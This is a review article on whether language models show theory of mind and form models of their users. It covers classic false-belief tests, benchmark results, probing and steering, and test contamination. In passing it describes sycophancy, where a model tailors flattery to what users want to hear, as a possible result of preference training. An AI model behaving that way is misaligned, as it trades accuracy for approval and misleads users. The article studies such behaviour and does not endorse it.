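# Theory of mind and user modeling by language models

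## What theory of mind is, and what a user model is

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge to others and to predict their behavior from them. People use it routinely, mostly without noticing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a woman searching through her purse. An onlooker supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in there. Having inferred this desire and belief from her behavior, the onlooker can guess what she will do when the purse turns out to be empty.

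In recent years researchers have asked whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do something similar. These models compute which words are likely to follow a given text. Researchers ask whether a model can work out what people described in text, such as characters in a story, believe and what they will do as a result. They also ask what a model infers about its user. A chatbot's answer may depend on a guess about the user's age, education or purpose. The model's internal representation of the user is its user model.

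### A question about chimpanzees

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has one. They defined having a theory of mind as attributing mental states to oneself and to others. They called it a theory because mental states are not directly observable and because anyone who infers them can use them to predict what others will do. They left open whether the chimpanzee's theory was good or complete.

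Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. They showed her short videotapes of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas. They froze the last five seconds of each tape and gave her two photographs, one of which showed the solution, such as stepping onto a box when the bananas hung from the ceiling. The trainer left the room while she chose so that he could not give the answer away. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials.

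That score settled little, and much of the paper deals with other ways to explain it. Sarah might have matched objects in the photograph to objects on the screen, but Premack and Woodruff ruled this out by including every object in every scene. She might also have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would do. To check, they filmed the problems again with a second actor. The first actor was Keith, her favorite trainer, and the second was "Bill", an acquaintance for whom she showed no affection. The photographs now showed either a success or a failure, such as the actor falling over the box. Sarah picked the good outcome eight times out of eight for Keith and twice out of eight for Bill. If she had been choosing what she would do herself, the actor should have made no difference. She might have just liked the pictures she chose for Bill, so in a later round the experimenters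 roughly matched the failure photographs for how much she liked them. She still chose a failure for Bill ten times out of twelve, and nine of those ten failures fitted the problem on the tape.

Premack and Woodruff found association the hardest alternative explanation to dismiss. Sarah had met similar situations in her own life, so she might have recognized a familiar sequence with its end missing and picked the piece that completed it. Premack and Woodruff replied that a theory yields predictions even for new sequences, where habit doesn't help. They thought the two explanations were compatible, since people also go by habit in familiar situations. Association is much harder to rule out for language models than it was for Sarah, because developers train them to complete sequences. A model's right answer about a familiar story is equally consistent with association and with a theory of mind.

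The evidence was also limited because nearly all of it concerned what the actor wanted, rather than what he knew or believed. Premack and Woodruff did use six tasks to test whether Sarah would expect less of a four-year-old child than of an adult. She chose the correct outcome five times out of six for each of them, but the test was inconclusive because, as the experimenters later recalled, children of about that age can do all six tasks. Thirty years later, Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the subsequent research and found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, but no evidence that they understand false beliefs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still describes it as doubtful that apes understand false beliefs.

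### Why the test needs a false belief

False beliefs matter so much because they make it possible to distinguish an observer who considers what someone believes from one who considers only the facts. Several commentators on the 1978 paper, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, made this point, and *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) explains the reasoning. Suppose Sally puts a marble in her basket, goes for a walk and comes back to fetch it. An observer who predicts that she will look in the basket may have thought about what she believes, or may simply know that the marble is there and expect people to go where things are. These two ways of reasoning lead to different predictions only if Sally's belief about where the marble is is false.

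Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test for children on this idea in 1983. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, simplified it into the version that most people know, which uses two dolls called Sally and Anne:

1. Sally puts a marble in her basket.
2. Sally leaves the room.
3. Anne takes the marble out of the basket and puts it in her own box. The child watches this happen; Sally does not.
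4. Sally comes back.
5. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

The right answer is the basket. Most children under four say the box, because they answer according to where the object really is. Psychologists use the term "false-belief task" for any test that involves predicting what someone with a mistaken belief will think or do.

The design rules out only one shortcut. Someone who always named the first hiding place would still give the correct answer, "basket," without considering what Sally believes.

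Bloom and German had wider doubts about the false-belief task. To pass, a child must follow two characters, remember both hiding places, realize that Sally could not have seen the move, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look rather than where she *should* look. A child who understands that people have beliefs can still fail at any of these. They point to the false-photograph task, in which an experimenter takes a picture of a scene, changes the scene, and asks what the picture shows. This task involves no false beliefs, yet three-year-olds fail it too. Children can also reason about minds without grasping false beliefs. Bloom and German cite a study by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds asking for a toy on a high shelf were more likely to name it and gesture to it if their parent had been out of the room when it was put there.

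Still, they wanted to keep the task for some purposes, arguing that success is informative even though failure may mean little. A chimpanzee that passed, they said, would be "big news". Success is much less informative for a system whose training text may include the story, the question and the answer than for an animal or a toddler new to the puppet story. Critics of the early tests on language models raised this problem, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) recount in their review *Understanding Large Language Models*.

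### Unexpected contents, and beliefs about beliefs

The other classic design is the unexpected-contents task, in which nothing moves. An experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties sweets and asks what is inside. The child says sweets. The experimenter opens the tube to reveal a pencil, then asks either what the child thought was in the tube before it was opened or what another child, who has not looked inside, will think is there. The correct answer to both questions is "sweets". Written versions for language models often describe a bag that is labeled "chocolate" but full of popcorn, and a person who has read only the label.

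Both designs test first-order belief, which is a belief about the world, such as "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket". A second-order belief is a belief about another person's belief. Suppose Sally, on her way out, looks back through the window and sees Anne move the marble, but Anne doesn't notice her. Sally now knows the marble is in the box, but Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket. If someone asks where Anne expects Sally to look, the correct answer is "the basket". Mental states can be nested further. Premack and Woodruff give the example "Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win", and remark that about four steps make people uncomfortable.

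Belief is only one part of theory of mind. The encyclopedia describes a standard set of tasks that test whether children understand that people can want different things, believe different things about the same situation, be ignorant of a fact, believe something false, and feel one emotion while displaying another. A "theory of mind" score can therefore mean different things, depending on which of these the test includes.

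### How a text predictor could come to model people

If a language model reasons about minds, it learned to do so in training, since nobody designs it to. Two stages of training could reward the ability.

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the ones before it. What an author writes next depends on what that author knows and is trying to do. For example, someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and is writing about a visit to the capital will probably mention the Opera House. A predictor that used only the facts would predict text about Canberra and do badly. The writer has a false belief, like Sally in the Sally-Anne test. In fiction, too, a detective who has not yet seen a letter cannot mention it, so a predictor that tracked what each character had seen would make fewer mistakes.

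Modelling people would therefore help a language model predict text, but training may not produce such modelling, since simpler cues (the topic, the vocabulary, a stock phrase) might be enough for most predictions. Some critics go further and argue that predicting the next word is too simple an objective to produce anything like cognition. Keller and Eisenmann disagree. They compare training to evolution, in which the simple goals of staying alive and reproducing have led animals to defend territories and form social bonds. The comparison shows that a simple objective can have complicated results, but only experiments can settle whether a given model has learned to model people.

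In later training, developers fine-tune the model to follow instructions, and human raters label its outputs by how well they match the desired behavior. Further training then makes the preferred kind of response more common. A good response depends on who is asking. A nurse and a frightened parent can type the same question about a rash and need different answers, so even a rough guess about the user should lead to better ratings. This training can also encourage sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of accuracy. A model can tailor its flattery to a particular person only if it has some information about what that person wants to hear.

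Many recent models are also trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text can be useful evidence, but it may not match the computation that led to the answer.

### Sally's beliefs, the user model and the stored profile

Suppose someone types, "My seminar is tomorrow and I still don't get this. Where will Sally look for the marble?" This example involves three different things that people regularly confuse when they discuss "what the AI knows about people."

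| | Example | Where it exists | Who can examine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A character's belief | Sally thinks the marble is in the basket | In the story, for the model to work out from the text | Anyone, by asking the model a question |
| The user model | The person asking is probably a student in a hurry | In the numbers the model computes during the conversation | Researchers with access to the model's internals |
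| The stored profile | "User is studying psychology" | In written notes that the product keeps and feeds back to the model in later conversations | The company, and the user where the product shows the notes |

A model can answer the question about Sally correctly without representing anything about the student, so a high score on story tests is at best indirect evidence about user models. A user model is also broader than theory of mind, because it may include the user's age or income, which are not mental states, as well as what the user believes or wants.

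Confusing a user model with a stored profile has practical consequences. A profile is ordinary text that someone can read, correct or delete. Deleting it does not stop the model from forming a new impression from the next message, because the wording, the spelling and the question itself all carry information about the writer. The profile can still influence the user model, because once the product adds it to a conversation, the model processes it along with everything else.

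### Reading and changing what is inside a model

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes text. They differ from the model's parameters, which are set during training and stay fixed across conversations. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer revises that list based on the surrounding text. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the list for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

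A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from these numbers. To build one for the user's age group, they collect conversations whose writers' ages they know, run them through the model, and record the activations at some layer. Then they fit a weight for each number. If *h* is the list of activations and *w* the list of weights, the probe computes

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

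which means multiplying each activation by its weight, adding up the results and adding a constant *b*. A score above zero means "older", say, and a score below zero "younger". The researchers then try the probe on conversations that they held back. Keller and Eisenmann note that neuroscientists do essentially the same with brain scans, but with far coarser data: one point in a typical scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, while every activation in a language model is open to inspection. A probe that works shows that the information is there, though the model may make no use of it.

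Steering tests for use. Researchers choose a direction *v* in the space of activations, for instance the average for older writers minus the average for younger ones, and add some amount of it while the model is running:

new *h* = *h* + *α* · *v*

The number *α* sets the strength of the push, and the user's message does not change. If the model now answers as though it were talking to an older person, the direction has a causal effect on what it writes. Too strong a push can garble the output, so researchers also have to check that the rest of the answer still makes sense.

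### Scores, measurements and changes in behavior

Premack and Woodruff had only Sarah's choices as evidence. Researchers who study language models can gather several kinds of evidence, and one kind can't substitute for another. A test score shows whether the model correctly answered a question about someone's mind when it was worded in one particular way. An internal measurement, such as a probe's accuracy, shows whether the model's activations contain information about a character or a user. A change in behavior shows whether the model acts differently when the other person's beliefs or identity differ. For example, it may explain a drug one way to an apparent doctor and another way to an apparent patient.

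Any of these can occur without the others. A model might answer correctly that a customer has not heard about a delay, then write her an email that assumes she has. It might clearly represent the user's age internally but give users of all ages the same answer. It might also answer two users differently because one wrote "mom" and the other "mum", without an internal representation of either person.

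## Tests made for children and patients, given to language models

Psychologists can interpret a child's score on the Sally-Anne task because decades of studies have recorded who passes it, at what age, and what else those children can do. No such record existed for language models when researchers began giving them the same tests. Researchers disagreed about what the models' high scores meant, which depends partly on what the tests detect in people.

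### What the tests detect in people

Wimmer and Perner (1983) told children aged three to nine a story in which a boy's mother moves his chocolate while he is out playing. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the cupboard where the boy had left the chocolate, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds (results as given in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026).

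Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith used their two-doll version to test an idea about autism. Of 27 typically developing preschoolers, 23 passed (85%), as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome (86%). Only 4 of 20 autistic children passed (20%). Neither general ability nor memory could explain the gap. The autistic children had higher verbal mental ages than the children with Down's syndrome, and every child could say where the marble was and where it had been at the start.

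Some autistic people pass false-belief tasks and still find social life difficult, so psychologists wrote harder tests. In Francesca Happé's strange stories (1994), a character says something that is not literally true, such as a white lie or a double bluff, and the participant has to explain why. Autistic participants often named a motive that did not fit the story, even when they had passed the simpler tasks. Stone and colleagues wrote the faux pas test in 1998 for adults with frontal lobe damage, and a children's version for studying autism followed a year later (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, 2026). A faux pas is a remark that unintentionally embarrasses or hurts someone, as when a guest mentions a surprise party to the woman it is for.

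The false-belief task tracks a change in early childhood, while the other two tests detect subtler difficulties in people who may already pass it. Psychologists still disagree about what those differences consist of.

Researchers dispute whether infants understand false beliefs. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that fifteen-month-olds looked longer when an actor searched for a toy where she had no reason to think it was, as if her choice surprised them. Scott and Baillargeon have since argued that children under two can pass a false-belief test when it doesn't depend on complex language. Cecilia Heyes objected in 2014 that infants might look longer because a scene differs from what they have just watched, and other laboratories have often failed to reproduce the looking results. If the infant findings hold up, the change around age four may have more to do with following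 the story and the question than with understanding beliefs. A text-only model can take only the version of the test that depends on language.

The other dispute is about whether autistic people lack a theory of mind, a supposed deficit that Baron-Cohen later called "mindblindness". Gernsbacher and Yergeau rejected the idea in *Empirical failures of the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind* (2019), arguing that important findings had not replicated and that different theory-of-mind tests often give different results for the same person. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, cite this critique when they warn that the false-belief task may not measure theory of mind accurately even in people. Kouwenhoven and colleagues defend the task by pointing to studies in which people scored consistently when retested, and in which the scores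 correlated with everyday abilities such as detecting lies.

### The first high scores

Michal Kosinski set off the debate about language models in early 2023 with a paper whose final version is *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). He wrote 40 new false-belief tasks, half about moved objects and half about mislabeled containers. In the final version, each task had eight stories. One described a false belief, and three were controls in which the character's belief was true. The other four were the same stories with the places or contents swapped. A model got credit for a task only if it answered all eight correctly, so a model that always named the first location, or always assumed a false belief, would score zero.

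Kosinski tested eleven models. The older ones solved no tasks. GPT-3 davinci-003, from November 2022, solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, which he compared to the performance of six-year-olds. He suggested that the ability might have emerged as a by-product of the models' improving language skills.

The scoring rule made a large difference. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, still credit davinci-003 with 93%, a score comparable to a nine-year-old's. That figure comes from the first version of Kosinski's paper, in which a model did not have to get all eight stories right.

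Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave a broader set of five tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B. They repeated each test in 15 separate chats and scored the answers by the rules used for people. About 50 people took each test for comparison. In the hinting test, the participant has to work out what someone wants from an indirect remark.

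| Test | GPT-4 against people | GPT-3.5 against people | LLaMA2-70B against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Both near perfect | Both near perfect | Both near perfect |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Strange stories | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Much worse | Better |

The team also wrote new items for the four tests that were already public, keeping the logic but changing the content. GPT-4 did about as well on these as on the originals, so memorized wording is unlikely to explain its scores.

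On the faux pas test, the model that did best on the other tests did badly, and the weakest one outscored people. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes she will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the only answer scored as correct is "no". GPT-4 recognized that Jill would feel hurt, but typically answered that the story did not make clear what Lisa knew, which is strictly true. The GPT models claimed that the speaker did know in only two of 349 responses.

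Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for GPT-4's low score: it could not infer what the speaker knew, it found several possibilities and could not rank them, or it could identify the most likely one but would not commit to it. When they asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4 answered every item correctly. Excessive caution therefore explains its low score better than a failure of inference does. LLaMA2's high score, by contrast, overstated its ability. The correct answer to the key question is always that the speaker did not know, so a model that tends to attribute ignorance to everyone does very well. Further tests that varied how likely the speaker was to know suggested that LLaMA2 had this bias.

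A study with different instructions supports the explanation that caution lowered GPT-4's score. In November 2023, Holl-Etten and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, telling them to choose the single most likely answer and to imagine themselves in the characters' position. GPT-4 scored 92% on an adult version of the faux pas test, close to the 95% that an earlier study had found for neurotypical adults. It had scored about 60% in the study by Strachan and colleagues. The two teams used different sets of questions and treated hedged answers differently, so the instructions may explain only part of the gap. GPT-4 still used hedging words such as "maybe" in up to 42% of its answers.

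On another of their tests, which asks why characters in seven short stories say what they say, GPT-4 scored 64% in English and 89% in German. Adults in an earlier study scored 64%. The 25-point difference between languages makes it hard to say whether GPT-4 matches or outperforms adults, particularly with so few stories.

In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), Max van Duijn and colleagues gave eleven models false-belief tasks, strange stories and other advanced tests that they also gave to children aged seven to ten. The GPT models with instruction tuning (the later training that teaches a model to follow requests) often outscored the children. Base models, which have had only next-word training, mostly failed. Li and colleagues note that the strong models' accuracy also fell on second-order tasks. Van Duijn's team suggested that instruction tuning helps because it rewards a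 model for taking the other speaker into account, much as people reward one another for doing so.

Winnie Street and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested deeper nesting of beliefs. They wrote seven stories about social situations, each with true-or-false statements about what one character thinks another believes, nested up to the sixth order. Overall, GPT-4 judged the statements as accurately as adults did, and it was more accurate on the sixth-order ones. Long chains of "thinks that" strain human memory, whereas a language model can access the whole text at every step, so the sixth-order result may reflect memory as much as reasoning about minds.

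### What text alone can teach

All of these studies relied mainly on a few models, many of them from companies that do not publish their training data. More recent work has used larger samples of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and has also examined the language-exposure hypothesis about people. According to this hypothesis, children learn to reason about minds partly from the language they hear, including talk about what people think and want. In studies, children who have mastered certain forms, such as verbs like "think" and the clauses that follow them, do better on false-belief tasks. Some training studies suggest that the language comes first, but much of the evidence is only correlational.

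A language model is a useful test case because it has no family and has never watched people search for things. If a model trained only on text tracks what a character knows, patterns in text are enough to produce that behavior, though children might acquire it in some other way.

Trott and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models from five families. They used 192 short passages, made from 12 scenarios with 16 versions each. In each passage one character puts an object in a start location and another moves it to an end location. The first character either watches the move or is away. The last sentence breaks off just before the place, as in "John thinks the book is in the..." or "John looks for the book in the...". Other versions vary which location comes first and which comes last, so that a model can't succeed by repeating the most recent one. The researchers took the probability that each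 model gave to the two possible completions and calculated

log odds = log *p*(start) − log *p*(end)

A positive value means that the model favors the place where John left the book. It should be positive when he was away and negative when he watched.

What the character had seen made a statistically reliable difference to the answers of 14 of the 41 models, always in the right direction. The best models got 74.5% of the passages right, and the average was 56.4%. A model that always named the same kind of location would get 50%. In an earlier study, 613 people had each read one passage, and 82.7% of them answered correctly. Models' accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in size.

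Trott and colleagues then found that the best model's log odds explained 26% of the variation between passages in people's answers. For all 41 models, knowing whether John had watched the move improved predictions of people's answers beyond what the model's log odds could predict. Whether he had watched also affected people's answers more than it affected any model's. The models fell notably short even though they train on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. People may also rely on experience of the physical world, dealing with other people, or something innate, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

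Learning from text does seem able to explain a smaller effect. People named the start location more often after "John thinks" than after "John looks for", whether or not he had seen the move. The models did the same on average, and the size of the human effect was almost exactly in the middle of theirs. A speaker who says "John thinks it's in the box" often implies that it isn't, or at least expresses doubt. A model can learn this association from ordinary usage.

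The study supports a limited version of the language-exposure hypothesis, in which text can teach some sensitivity to what others know. The models tested had less of this sensitivity than people do. The 74.5% is not an upper limit for AI in general. The researchers left out the most capable commercial models because nobody outside the companies knows how the models' training or added tools affect their scores, so a near-perfect result from one would be weak evidence about what text alone can teach.

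### When "thinks" gives the answer away

Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran the same 192 passages on 17 open-weight models and analyzed false-belief and true-belief passages separately. Larger models were more accurate on false beliefs but less accurate on true ones. The word "thinks" also raised accuracy on false-belief passages, where the character had missed the move, and lowered it on true-belief passages, where the character had watched it.

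Their results for OLMo 2, a model family with public training data, show how large these effects can be. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for base models of four sizes, measured in billions of parameters.

| Model size | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 29 | 77 | 75 |
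| 7 billion | 4 | 56 | 100 | 69 |
| 13 billion | 54 | 94 | 90 | 19 |
| 32 billion | 83 | 98 | 75 | 35 |

The 13-billion model would look excellent on a test made up only of false-belief stories with "thinks", where it scores 94%. But it also names the start location in 81% of the stories where the character saw the object move, a difference of only 13 percentage points. For the 32-billion model, the difference is 58 points with "goes to get" and 33 points with "thinks". With "goes to get", its answers therefore depend more on what the character saw, even though it has the highest false-belief score with "thinks".

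The researchers also used steering to test whether "thinks" itself caused the shift. They averaged the difference in a 7-billion-parameter model's activations between pairs of passages that differed only in using "thinks" or "goes to get". Adding this average difference to the model's activations on "goes to get" passages raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true beliefs, as the word "thinks" had done.

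Instruction tuning made the pattern somewhat weaker. Training for step-by-step reasoning made it stronger, although the researchers measured only next-word probabilities, so these models could not write out a chain of thought first. Kouwenhoven and colleagues think a learned association with "thinks" can interfere with whatever ability the models have to reason about beliefs, sometimes raising the score and sometimes lowering it. They do not conclude that the models lack this ability.

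### More kinds of test

Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) assembled a much wider collection in *CogToM*. It has 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, based on 46 kinds of task, most adapted from psychology. GPT-5.1 generated many of the stories, and 49 people helped check and annotate them. The team tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, asking each question five times with the options in different orders.

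Average accuracy rose from about 45–55% for the Llama 2 models of 2023 to more than 80% for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max in late 2025. On the kinds of task that earlier collections had already used, scores clustered between 90% and 100%, so those tasks no longer distinguish well between good models. The newer tasks were harder. In one group, where the model has to work out what someone else can perceive, median accuracy was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

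The order of difficulty also differed from that in children. Children learn fairly early to judge what someone knows by what they have seen, and later learn that a person can feel one emotion and show another. GPT-5.1 scored 62% on the early skill and 96% on the later one. Qwen-7B, an older and smaller model, scored 71% on hidden emotions but 5% on a task about differing tastes, which very young children can manage.

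Tong and colleagues suggest that models reproduce patterns in language about minds without the grounding in perception that children have. That would fit the results, since people often write about hidden feelings but rarely explain that someone who hasn't looked in a box doesn't know what is inside. The test format may also have lowered some scores. The team turned tasks that children do with real objects and pictures into written descriptions, and the models may have had difficulty with the spatial ones. The team also told the models to answer immediately with an option letter.

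Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used games instead of stories. By "mentalization" they mean inferring others' beliefs and intentions to guide one's own choices. In one game, the player was an employee who decided in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decided whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adjusted to the player's expectations, so a good player had to anticipate how it would react. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players. GPT-4.1 earned much less and almost always shirked, but it did as well as people when prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

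The other game was rock-paper-scissors against algorithms of three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 earned more than people did against each one, and its results improved as the opponent became more sophisticated, while people's results got slightly worse.

Winning a game is better evidence of theory of mind than answering a question about a story, because the player has to use a prediction about the opponent. Sohail and colleagues compared players' moves in the employer game with several mathematical descriptions of strategy. The best fit for both people and GPT-5 was a strategy that takes into account how one's own moves affect the opponent. But when they simulated GPT-5 with this strategy, the simulation switched between working and shirking less often than GPT-5 did. The study included 2,099 runs of language models, but runs of the same model behaved very similarly, so they are closer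 to one player repeating the game many times than to a sample of different people.

### Reading one's own knowledge into others

People who know a fact tend to overestimate how likely others are to know it, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom found it in adults' false-belief reasoning in 2007, using a story in which someone moves a girl's violin to another container while she is away. Adults who knew which container now held the violin gave a higher probability that she would look there than adults who did not know, at least when it was a plausible place to look. In 2014 Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt repeated the experiment with more people and found a considerably smaller effect.

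A bias like this can be evidence about how a system reaches its answers. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), who edited the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, observe that cognitive scientists use bias to study how the mind is structured, while engineers treat it as a fault to correct. A model that made the same graded error as people would be more likely to reason as they do than one that made different errors or none.

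The story tests offer only indirect evidence about the curse of knowledge in language models. In the table above, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with "goes to get" sent the character to the object's real location in 96% of the false-belief stories. This resembles an extreme curse of knowledge, but the model may only have been reporting where the object was. With "thinks", the larger models made the opposite error, attributing false beliefs to people who had watched the move. LLaMA2 also appeared to overestimate people's ignorance on the faux pas test, whereas the curse of knowledge would make a model underestimate it.

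Models that make these errors may still have the human bias, which is a modest shift in probability that a test can easily miss if it counts only right and wrong answers. A closer equivalent of Birch and Bloom's experiment would give a model two versions of a story, only one of which reveals where the violin is now, and compare the probability it assigns to each place in each version.

### Why a good test for children may fail for models

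In their letter *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) praise Kosinski's use of control stories but ask for more, especially tests of whether associative learning could explain the results. They recommend following the example of researchers who study children and animals, who have built their case gradually from many kinds of evidence.

A model may answer by association even when the test stories are new. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the OLMo 2 training data and did not find the 192 passages they used. But the passages closely follow the Sally-Anne format, which a model may have learned from other examples or from published explanations of the test.

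This is why a test that works well for comparing children can work badly for comparing models. Among children of the same age who can follow the story, passing or failing plausibly depends on whether they can reason about a belief that conflicts with the facts. Models also differ in size, training text and later tuning, and any of these could raise a model's score by making it better at recognizing this kind of story. Trott and colleagues therefore warn that the task may not be equally valid for people and models.

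The same problem limits what a score can be used to predict. A psychologist who learns that a child passes the false-belief task can reasonably expect the child to understand that seeing leads to knowing, because children usually learn that first. GPT-5.1 scored only 62% on that skill, so the same expectation does not hold for models. Failures are no easier to interpret, since GPT-4 failed faux pas questions but answered them perfectly when they were reworded to ask for the most likely explanation.

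A language model's success on a test is more informative when the familiar answer is wrong. In 2023, Tomer Ullman made small changes to the standard stories so that their usual answers no longer applied. A leading model of the time had answered the original stories correctly but began to fail on the changed ones.

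## Altered and linked questions that check what a passing score means

An altered test is a standard story with one small change that either reverses the right answer or should not affect it. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) makes eight such changes to two stories that Kosinski had used.

### The transparent bag

The first was about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". In Kosinski's version, Sam finds the bag, can't see inside and reads the label, so she should believe that it contains chocolate.

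In Ullman's version, the bag is again full of popcorn with a "chocolate" label, but it is now described as clear plastic with its contents visible. Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before, and reads the label. She should now believe it contains popcorn, because she can see inside.

Both researchers had GPT-3.5 complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". It gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% in the original story and 95% when the bag was transparent. Other changes to the story also had little effect.

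| Change to the story | What Sam should believe | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Nothing based on the label | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it holds popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |

When Ullman used a sentence about what Sam loves eating instead, GPT-3.5 did favor popcorn for the transparent bag, by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of his paper had reported a failure here too, which he traced to an accidental double space in the prompt that made the model favor chocolate. GPT-3.5 was sometimes right, but its answers depended on details that have nothing to do with Sam.

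In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. GPT-3.5 still answered that John would think the cat was in the basket in two altered versions, one where both containers were transparent and another where Mark had phoned John to say he was going to move the cat. When asked about Mark instead, GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that he thought the cat was in the basket, even though he had moved it himself.

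Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than they would in an average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorized answers, and a score of 99% would hide that.

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) ran a wider set of stress tests in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unintended cues from the people around him. Models failed on the items designed to defeat shortcuts, which suggested that shallow rules of thumb could explain their earlier successes.

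### What else an alteration tests

Ullman later co-wrote a critique of this method, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), which points out that an altered story often requires extra skills. Answering the transparent-bag question correctly requires knowing what transparency is and applying that knowledge to Sam, so a wrong answer may reflect a poor grasp of transparent bags rather than of beliefs.

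Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this by changing the transparent-bag story a little at a time. Their results suggest that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. This makes the failure more specific, but it is still relevant to theory of mind, because working out what people believe depends heavily on working out what they can see. In the tests by Tong and colleagues, GPT-5.1 was also weak at working out what people can see.

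The wording of an altered story can also mislead. In one item from Shapira's team, a hard drive contains audio files but is "confusingly" labeled "video files". A new engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, and then she reads the label. The intended answer is that she believes her boss. Hu and colleagues object that "confusingly" hints that somebody is about to be confused. Shapira's team had already suggested that training models to be cooperative might make them focus too much on a false label, since people rarely mention things that don't matter.

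Ullman called his changes trivial, assuming that people would handle them easily. But people also did worse on altered stories than on the originals when Strachan's team tested them. The models did significantly worse than the people, so the alterations still revealed a difference, but a smaller one than a comparison with perfect human scores would suggest. Hu and colleagues recommend always measuring human performance and adding control questions that test the extra skill separately. If a model correctly answers that people can see through clear plastic but still answers that Sam expects chocolate, its failure is much better evidence of a problem with reasoning about beliefs.

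### Tests that end up in the training data

Altered tests also lose value once researchers publish them. Contamination occurs when a model trains on a test's questions or close copies of them, and the model may then remember the answers. Keller and Eisenmann think GPT-4's training data probably included the older theory-of-mind tests. Kosinski wrote new stories to avoid contamination, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues did not find their passages in the training data of OLMo 2 or its successor, OLMo 3.

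A new story protects only against past contamination. Ullman declined to supply a systematic set of alterations, partly because later models could train on it and pass without showing him what they had learned. He apologized in a footnote because his own paper would probably cause the same problem.

Hu and colleagues use "training away" for updates that fix the particular failures researchers have reported without changing how the model solves the problem. They compare it to correcting a multiplication program that only looks up answers in a table. Adding the right answer after every mistake raises the program's score, but it never learns to multiply. They recommend testing openly available models that stay fixed. But this would leave out the most capable commercial models, which matter most to users.

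Later successes are hard to interpret because a newer model that answers the transparent-bag question correctly may reason better about what Sam can see, or it may have been trained on Ullman's paper and the many discussions of it.

The argument over Kosinski's results continued into July 2025, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published his final paper, printed the letter from Pang and colleagues asking for tests of associative learning. New stories alone can't meet that request, because they guard only against memorized answers.

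### Where written reasoning helped and where it hurt

Ullman tested one model on a handful of stories. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, used the same idea to build a dataset of 1,088 questions. They wrote seven basic scenarios and altered each in up to ten ways, five of which came from Ullman. Following Kosinski's template, they also asked about characters who knew the truth or found the container open.

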